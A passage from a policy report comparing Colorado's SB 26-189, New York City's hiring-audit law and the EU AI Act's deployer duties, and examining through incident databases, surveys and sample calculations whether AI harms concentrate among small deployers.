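The bill also based its exemption on staff and revenue when it should have used the number of people affected. A property manager with 20 employees could have screened 50,000 applicants a year and still been exempt. Because the exemption covered the whole act, it would have freed small developers as well as small deployers. Most of the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' interviews were small enough to qualify. A town could have bought an untested product from such a vendor without either of them having to explain it to anyone.

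Legislators can ease this problem by choosing duties whose cost rises with the number of decisions. SB 26-189 mostly does this by abolishing the programme and the assessments and keeping the letters and reviews, which would cost the landlord in the example about $80 a year. He would also have to learn the rules, draft a notice and arrange some training, but the fixed cost would be much smaller than that of a yearly assessment. This smaller fixed cost is a fair reason for the new law to have no exemption by size.

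The vendor could do the assessment instead, and would need to do it only once. If a vendor spent $60,000 on a much more thorough assessment and recovered the cost from 1,000 landlords like this one, each would pay $60 a year, or $3 per decision. Colorado's new law forgoes this saving because it no longer requires the vendor to describe its evaluation.

### How New York City's hiring audits worked

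New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to employers of every size since July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, then divides it by the rate for the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If the tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. Discrimination lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a low ratio.

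The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, two of the grounds on which Derek Mobley sued Workday. It also doesn't test whether the software picks good employees.

The city's rules make compliance easier for small employers in one respect. An employer may rely on an audit that draws on other employers' data if it has never used the tool or has contributed its own data to the audit. A firm with few applicants gets better evidence about bias from a shared audit than from its own records.

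The results have been poor. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

We can't tell from this how many of the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview can decide that the law does not apply, and nobody outside the company can easily check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean either that the employer ignored the law or that it was exempt.

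This freedom may also skew which audit results are published. Nearly all of the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with an embarrassing result also had a strong reason to conclude that its tool was not covered.

The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied largely on complaints and had received two in two years. It had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

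An applicant who never receives a notice has no way of knowing that software rejected her, so she would not know to complain. Two complaints in a city of more than eight million people therefore do not show that employers were complying.

Colorado's law leaves employers less room to exempt themselves. In one example from the August draft rules, an employer that gives equal weight to a score and to interviewers' ratings must send an explanation. The October draft goes further. According to Crenshaw, it presumes that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the result was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial other information.

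Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with good software. He is right about the logic, but only the employer has records of how it decided. Without the presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove how the employer made its decision, and Colorado could end up with New York's problem. The presumption could be hard on a small employer that reviews applications carefully but keeps no notes.

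### What the EU will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act puts most of the technical work on the providers of high-risk systems, who must test and document them before sale. The high-risk list includes software for hiring, credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits, and face recognition by police. The list doesn't include private housing, so a tenant score would be covered only if it counted as evaluating someone's creditworthiness. The act's definition of AI also excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people, so it probably wouldn't cover MiDAS.

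Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Where they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and representative. They must monitor the system, stop using it if it seems to pose a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at work, and deployers must tell people when a system on the list helps make decisions about them.

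Article 26 bars police from making any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a face match from recorded images. The rule would apply equally to a nine-officer force and a national one. But it might not have protected Robert Dillon, because a witness had also picked him from a line-up, so the detective could have argued that he did not rely solely on the match.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, before first using it. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people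 can complain. They then send the results to the national authority that supervises the market.

A village council that buys a welfare risk score would have to do all this, since Article 27 has no exemption for small public bodies. A small private employer that buys hiring software would not, although Article 26 would still apply to it. Amsterdam did far more than Article 27 requires before it dropped Smart Check, and it found the system's bias only by running a pilot. A village could complete the form with a few days' work, but the form would not have uncovered that bias.

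The act gives small firms limited relief. It caps fines for breaking the deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the cap is the lower of the two. A firm with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €60,000. National governments must also offer training and advice suited to small firms and, where appropriate, local authorities. The EU's AI Office must produce a template for the rights assessment, and a deployer may reuse an assessment that it or the provider has already done for a similar case. These measures make compliance cheaper without weakening protection for the people affected, whereas the Colorado exemption bill would have weakened it.

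The duties were supposed to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027. The delay gives small deployers time to prepare and providers time to produce the instructions that deployers need. Until the duties start, a Dutch welfare applicant will have few of these protections, though she still has rights under EU data protection law.

### What a deployer without technical staff could do

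Suppose a deployer has ten employees, none of whom can test software. The three laws would ask quite different things of it:

| | Colorado's SB 26-189 | New York's Local Law 144 | EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief for small deployers | None by size | None by size, but shared audits | Lower fines, training, templates |
| What it could do alone | Post a notice, write letters, reconsider cases | Post the audit and notify applicants | Follow instructions, keep records, name an overseer, describe likely harms |
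| What it needs from others | Reasons for the output and the system's limits | An independent audit | Instructions, logs and test results from the provider |
| Who would check | State attorney general, mostly after complaints | City department, mostly after complaints | National authorities, which receive the rights assessments |

The duties in Colorado's SB 26-189 suit a small landlord best, because a landlord can reread an application and phone a previous landlord without understanding statistics. The main difficulty is finding a reviewer with an open mind. The law does not require a reviewer who had no part in the original decision, so in a two-person office the reviewer may be the person who trusted the score, or her business partner.

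Case-by-case review is also a slow way to find a fault in the software. Suppose a tenant score wrongly rejects ten applicants a year at a small property manager, one of them asks for a review, and the reviewer corrects the mistake. The other nine remain rejected, and the vendor never learns of the errors. If property managers had to report each reversal to the vendor, it could combine reports from hundreds of customers and might notice that applicants with vouchers kept winning their appeals. SB 26-189 does not require such reports. EU law comes closer by requiring deployers to inform the provider when they identify a serious risk, but one overturned rejection is unlikely to qualify.

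New York's approach produces better evidence about the software, provided an audit takes place. The employer needs no expertise because it can pay an auditor or share the cost with the vendor's other customers. The approach's main weakness is that an employer can avoid the audit by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it. A city could fix this by requiring the vendor to commission the audit before selling the tool to anyone in the city, which would also spare small employers the decision.

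The EU AI Act requires the widest range of work from deployers, and some of it will be beyond a small one. An employee can keep logs and follow instructions, but will struggle to recognise that a plausible risk score is wrong for one group of people, even with the authority to overrule it. The act relies on the provider to have found such problems already.

Regulators in all three places would have far more deployers than they could inspect, so enforcement would depend heavily on complaints from affected people. Colorado's letters could help, because everyone who received an adverse decision would learn that software was involved and what result it gave. In New York, an applicant usually learns this only if the employer admits that its tool is covered. Many people may still not act on a letter, just as few of the people Michigan accused of fraud appealed.

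A regulator could check small deployers without waiting for complaints. An investigator might ask 50 landlords for their last ten rejection letters and see whether each letter names the software, gives a specific reason and explains how to get a review. Checking the letters would take about 42 hours at five minutes each and require no technical knowledge. Testing whether the scores were accurate would require the vendor's data, which the attorney general would do better to request from the vendor than from its thousand customers.

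## Whether harms concentrate among small deployers

Harms concentrate among small deployers if those deployers do more harm per use of AI than large ones do. Suppose police run 100,000 face recognition searches, which lead to ten known wrongful arrests. Small agencies run 20,000 of the searches and make four of the wrongful arrests, or one per 5,000 searches. Larger agencies run the other 80,000 and make six, or one per 13,333. The small agencies' rate is about 2.7 times as high, although the larger agencies made more of the wrongful arrests. If small agencies had run 60,000 of the 100,000 searches and made the same four wrongful arrests, their rate would be less than half that of the larger agencies.

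In general, if small deployers have a share *u* of the use and a share *h* of the harm, the ratio of their rate to everyone else's is

[*h*/(1 − *h*)] ÷ [*u*/(1 − *u*)]

Agencies with fewer than 100 officers account for two of the 17 known wrongful arrests in the United States. They would have the same rate of wrongful arrests per search as larger agencies if they ran about 12% of all searches, but nobody knows what share they run. Even knowing that share might not show whether the rates differ, because there are so few cases. Two out of 17 is consistent with a long-run share of wrongful arrests anywhere from about 1% to 36%, so only a share of searches outside that range would be good evidence of a difference.

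When one agency runs searches for another, it is harder to calculate how often each agency's searches lead to wrongful arrests. Jacksonville Beach made its arrest after a search by the much larger Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Suppose a small department runs 20 searches a year, asks its neighbours for 80 more, and makes one wrongful arrest. If the logs list each search under the agency that ran it, the department seems to make one wrongful arrest per 20 searches, when the true figure is one per 100.

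### What incident counts mix together

The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use a system, how often it does harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out. If *E* is the number of uses, *r* the harm per use and *q* the chance that a harm enters the records, then

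recorded incidents = *E* × *r* × *q*

The ratio of 2.7 above assumes that *q*, the chance that a wrongful arrest becomes public, is the same for small and large agencies. If a wrongful arrest by a large agency is twice as likely to become public as one by a small agency, the small agencies' true rate is 5.3 times the large agencies' rate. If it is half as likely, the ratio is 1.3.

Self-driving vehicles are a rare case with usable figures for both harm and use. US rules require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues count 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate from industry figures that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

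The same researchers could not determine from the available evidence whether wrongful arrests after face searches were becoming more frequent. Using a language model to search the AI Incident Database, they found six matching entries for 2022, covering six people, and six for 2024, covering between 15 and 71. They could not calculate rates because nobody systematically counts searches by state and local police, who run most of them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has documented about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies up to April 2023. Florida's FACES system would run more searches than that in under eight months at the rate given in Robert Dillon's original complaint.

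Mengesha and colleagues used the share of places whose police have the technology instead of the number of searches. That share was 20% in a sample of 268 cities in 2020, and they estimate 32% for 2025, with a range of 25% to 56%. This is a reasonable proxy for national growth, but it can't be used to compare agencies by size, because a town that runs ten searches a year counts as much as a city that runs 10,000.

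### How the two main databases collect incidents

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, which editors then review. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, about 40 each. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what a fairly small group of people happens to read. Its *Initial Collection Methodology* calls the contents "public incidents", meaning those that attracted press coverage.

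Editors of the AI Incident Database record who built each system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell them to tag a deployer by name and by class, such as "law firms", in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. The guide has no field for size, so a two-lawyer firm would get the same class tag as Sullivan & Cromwell. A researcher could look up each deployer's size by hand, as Pfefferkorn did for law firms that filed invented citations.

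The other main source is the OECD's incident monitor. It draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models identify events in which AI did harm or plausibly could have. Another model then fills in details such as the country, industry and type of harm, using three articles from highly ranked outlets.

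The OECD's entries do not list the deployer's size. The one on Dillon, *Florida Man Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty AI Facial Recognition Match*, gives the industry as "Government, security, and defence" but has no field for the police department.

The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days and is likely to record later ones as a separate incident. A wrongful arrest that leads to a lawsuit, a ruling and a settlement could therefore count several times. This probably inflates the number of big-city cases, which tend to stay in the news longer.

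The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports from the public to its sources on AI incidents. Court rulings would be especially useful for studying small deployers, because a lawsuit against a small town leaves a court record even if no large newspaper covers it. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory.

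### Analyses by type of deployer

There seems to be no published analysis of either database by deployer size. The closest is *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which covers 962 entries in the AI Incident Database. Sixteen large technology companies were developers or deployers in 35% of them. Among entries where the developer and the deployer were different known organisations, 37% involved a government body whose use of AI harmed the public, and about a third of those concerned police. The government category combines national ministries with towns. The researchers warn that a small team of editors submitted many of the police reports, so the police share may reflect the editors' interests.

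*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists Tesla, Facebook, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Cruise as the deployers with the most entries in the database, together accounting for about a quarter of the total. Most of these companies have enormous numbers of users, so they could have many incidents but a low rate per use.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases and found that 6,771 of 9,001 incidents, or 75%, involved no company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This does not show that small organisations caused three quarters of the incidents. The unregistered group includes public agencies of every size, as well as OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

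Other studies sort incidents by different features. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses 480 incident records listing sector, technology, severity and location. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* groups news reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes other large-scale analyses of types of harm, accountability and developers' mistaken assumptions.

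### Reporting biases in both directions

Before an incident enters a database, someone must notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it, and pass the record to someone who will report it. The database must then pick up the report. Small differences at each of these five stages multiply. To use invented figures, if a large agency's errors each had an 80% chance of passing each stage, about 33% would reach the database. If a small agency's errors had a 60% chance at each stage, about 8% would, so the large agency's errors would be about four times as likely to appear.

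Harms from small deployers may well be missed at several stages. A clerk might draft a letter with a personal chatbot account, and if the letter is wrong, her employer may not know that AI was involved. A town without a local newspaper also has nobody to report the mistake. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations.

Voluntary disclosure does little to correct this. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues could compare company filings from before and after the incident. Most of these incidents were at very large companies with lawyers and legal duties to investors, and a three-doctor clinic has even less reason to announce an error.

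Other biases make small deployers look worse than they are. Richards and colleagues note that the press favours surprising or controversial events, and a large agency's routine errors are neither. Atherton and McGregor think harms that unfold "as ordinary administration" may be underrepresented. A benefits office that wrongly refuses a few people every day would fit that description.

The largest distortion may come from counting database entries instead of people harmed. Michigan's unemployment system falsely accused about 40,000 people of fraud, and a database could list this as one incident. If 1,000 towns each harmed ten people, the database could have 1,000 entries for a quarter as many people. Comparing the rates of harm would still require knowing how many decisions the state and the towns made.

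These biases distort counts of some harms more than others. A wrongful arrest usually involves one person, so counting entries instead of people makes little difference, and the main problem is probably that small-town cases stay hidden. A single entry about a benefits system can cover many people, so counting entries badly understates the harm that large agencies do.

### What small governments say about their own use

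Nearly 90% of Pennsylvania's 2,555 municipalities have fewer than 10,000 residents. In *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) surveyed local officials in the state and got 35 responses, mostly from senior staff in places with 5,000 to 20,000 people. Two thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, and more than a quarter used free personal accounts. Most had no policy on it. They mainly used it for writing, summarising and meeting notes, though a handful mentioned surveillance and identification.

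Half of the respondents named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, and 38% named money, a difference of about four people among the 35 surveyed. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was self-selected. The survey is useful evidence that some small governments use AI without rules, but it did not measure harm.

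National surveys barely reach the smallest towns. Alton Henley, a dean at a Maryland college, argues in Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* that policymakers know almost nothing about these towns. A 2024 survey by the International City/County Management Association, a professional body for local government managers, drew 635 responses, only 12 of them from places with fewer than 5,000 people. Eleven of those 12 (92%) said they used AI. Even if the 12 were a random sample, the true share could be as low as 62%. They were also probably unusual, because many small towns have no professional manager to join the association or answer its survey.

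Henley's figure of 16,000 towns is probably too high. His own breakdown adds up to about 14,000, and the Census Bureau's 2019 figure is nearly 15,000. This hardly affects his argument, since 12 responses cover less than 0.1% of towns by any of these counts. He estimates that a proper national study would cost about $200,000 and take nine months. It would sample from the Census of Governments, which includes towns that belong to no association.

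Larger governments also lack expertise. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* cites US surveys from 2024 in which only 20% of state chief information officers and 25% of local IT executives were even slightly confident that their technology staff had the expertise to deal with generative AI. This is some evidence against a simple link between size and capacity, but a town with an IT executive is better equipped than one where the clerk does everything.

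### Records that could supply a rate

Some governments collect records of AI use or harm, but none of those below allows a comparison of small and large deployers:

| Record | Who collects it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Automated-vehicle crashes | US federal government | Covers only vehicles |
| Face recognition searches | Congress's auditor, for seven federal agencies | Omits state and local police |
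| Serious incidents involving high-risk AI | EU authorities, with deployer duties from December 2027 | No duty to combine or publish the reports |
| Critical safety incidents | California, and New York from January 2027 | Covers only frontier developers |
| Public-sector AI projects | European Commission, and researchers for Latin America and the Caribbean | Lists projects, with no count of errors per decision |

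Mengesha and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction other than the EU, California and New York that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. They also say that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious.

An inventory of AI systems could show which agencies use a product, but the OECD says existing inventories are often not updated. Of the nearly 1,500 projects in the European Commission's collection, 58% were still in planning, development or pilots. To help calculate a rate of harm, an inventory would also need to include each agency's size and the number of decisions it makes with the system each year.

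For face recognition, the most useful record would be a search log that lists the agency that requested each search, the agency that ran it, and whether an arrest followed. A shared system such as FACES would be a good place to start because departments of many sizes use the same software. Courts and prosecutors would have to supply the outcomes.

Wrongful arrests are so rare that a study comparing their rates at large and small agencies would have to be large. If large agencies made one wrongful arrest per 10,000 searches and small agencies made 2.7, researchers would need about 100,000 searches from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would get an answer sooner by studying a more common error, such as a search whose top candidate is the wrong person.

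Benefits decisions are easier to study because auditors can reopen the files, as Michigan did, without waiting for anyone to complain. If large agencies got 1% of decisions wrong and small agencies got 2.7% wrong, about 1,000 files from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. An auditor could take ten files from each of 100 small agencies, but would need a larger sample if a few agencies made most of the errors. At 15 minutes a file, reviewing 1,000 files from each group would take 250 hours per group.
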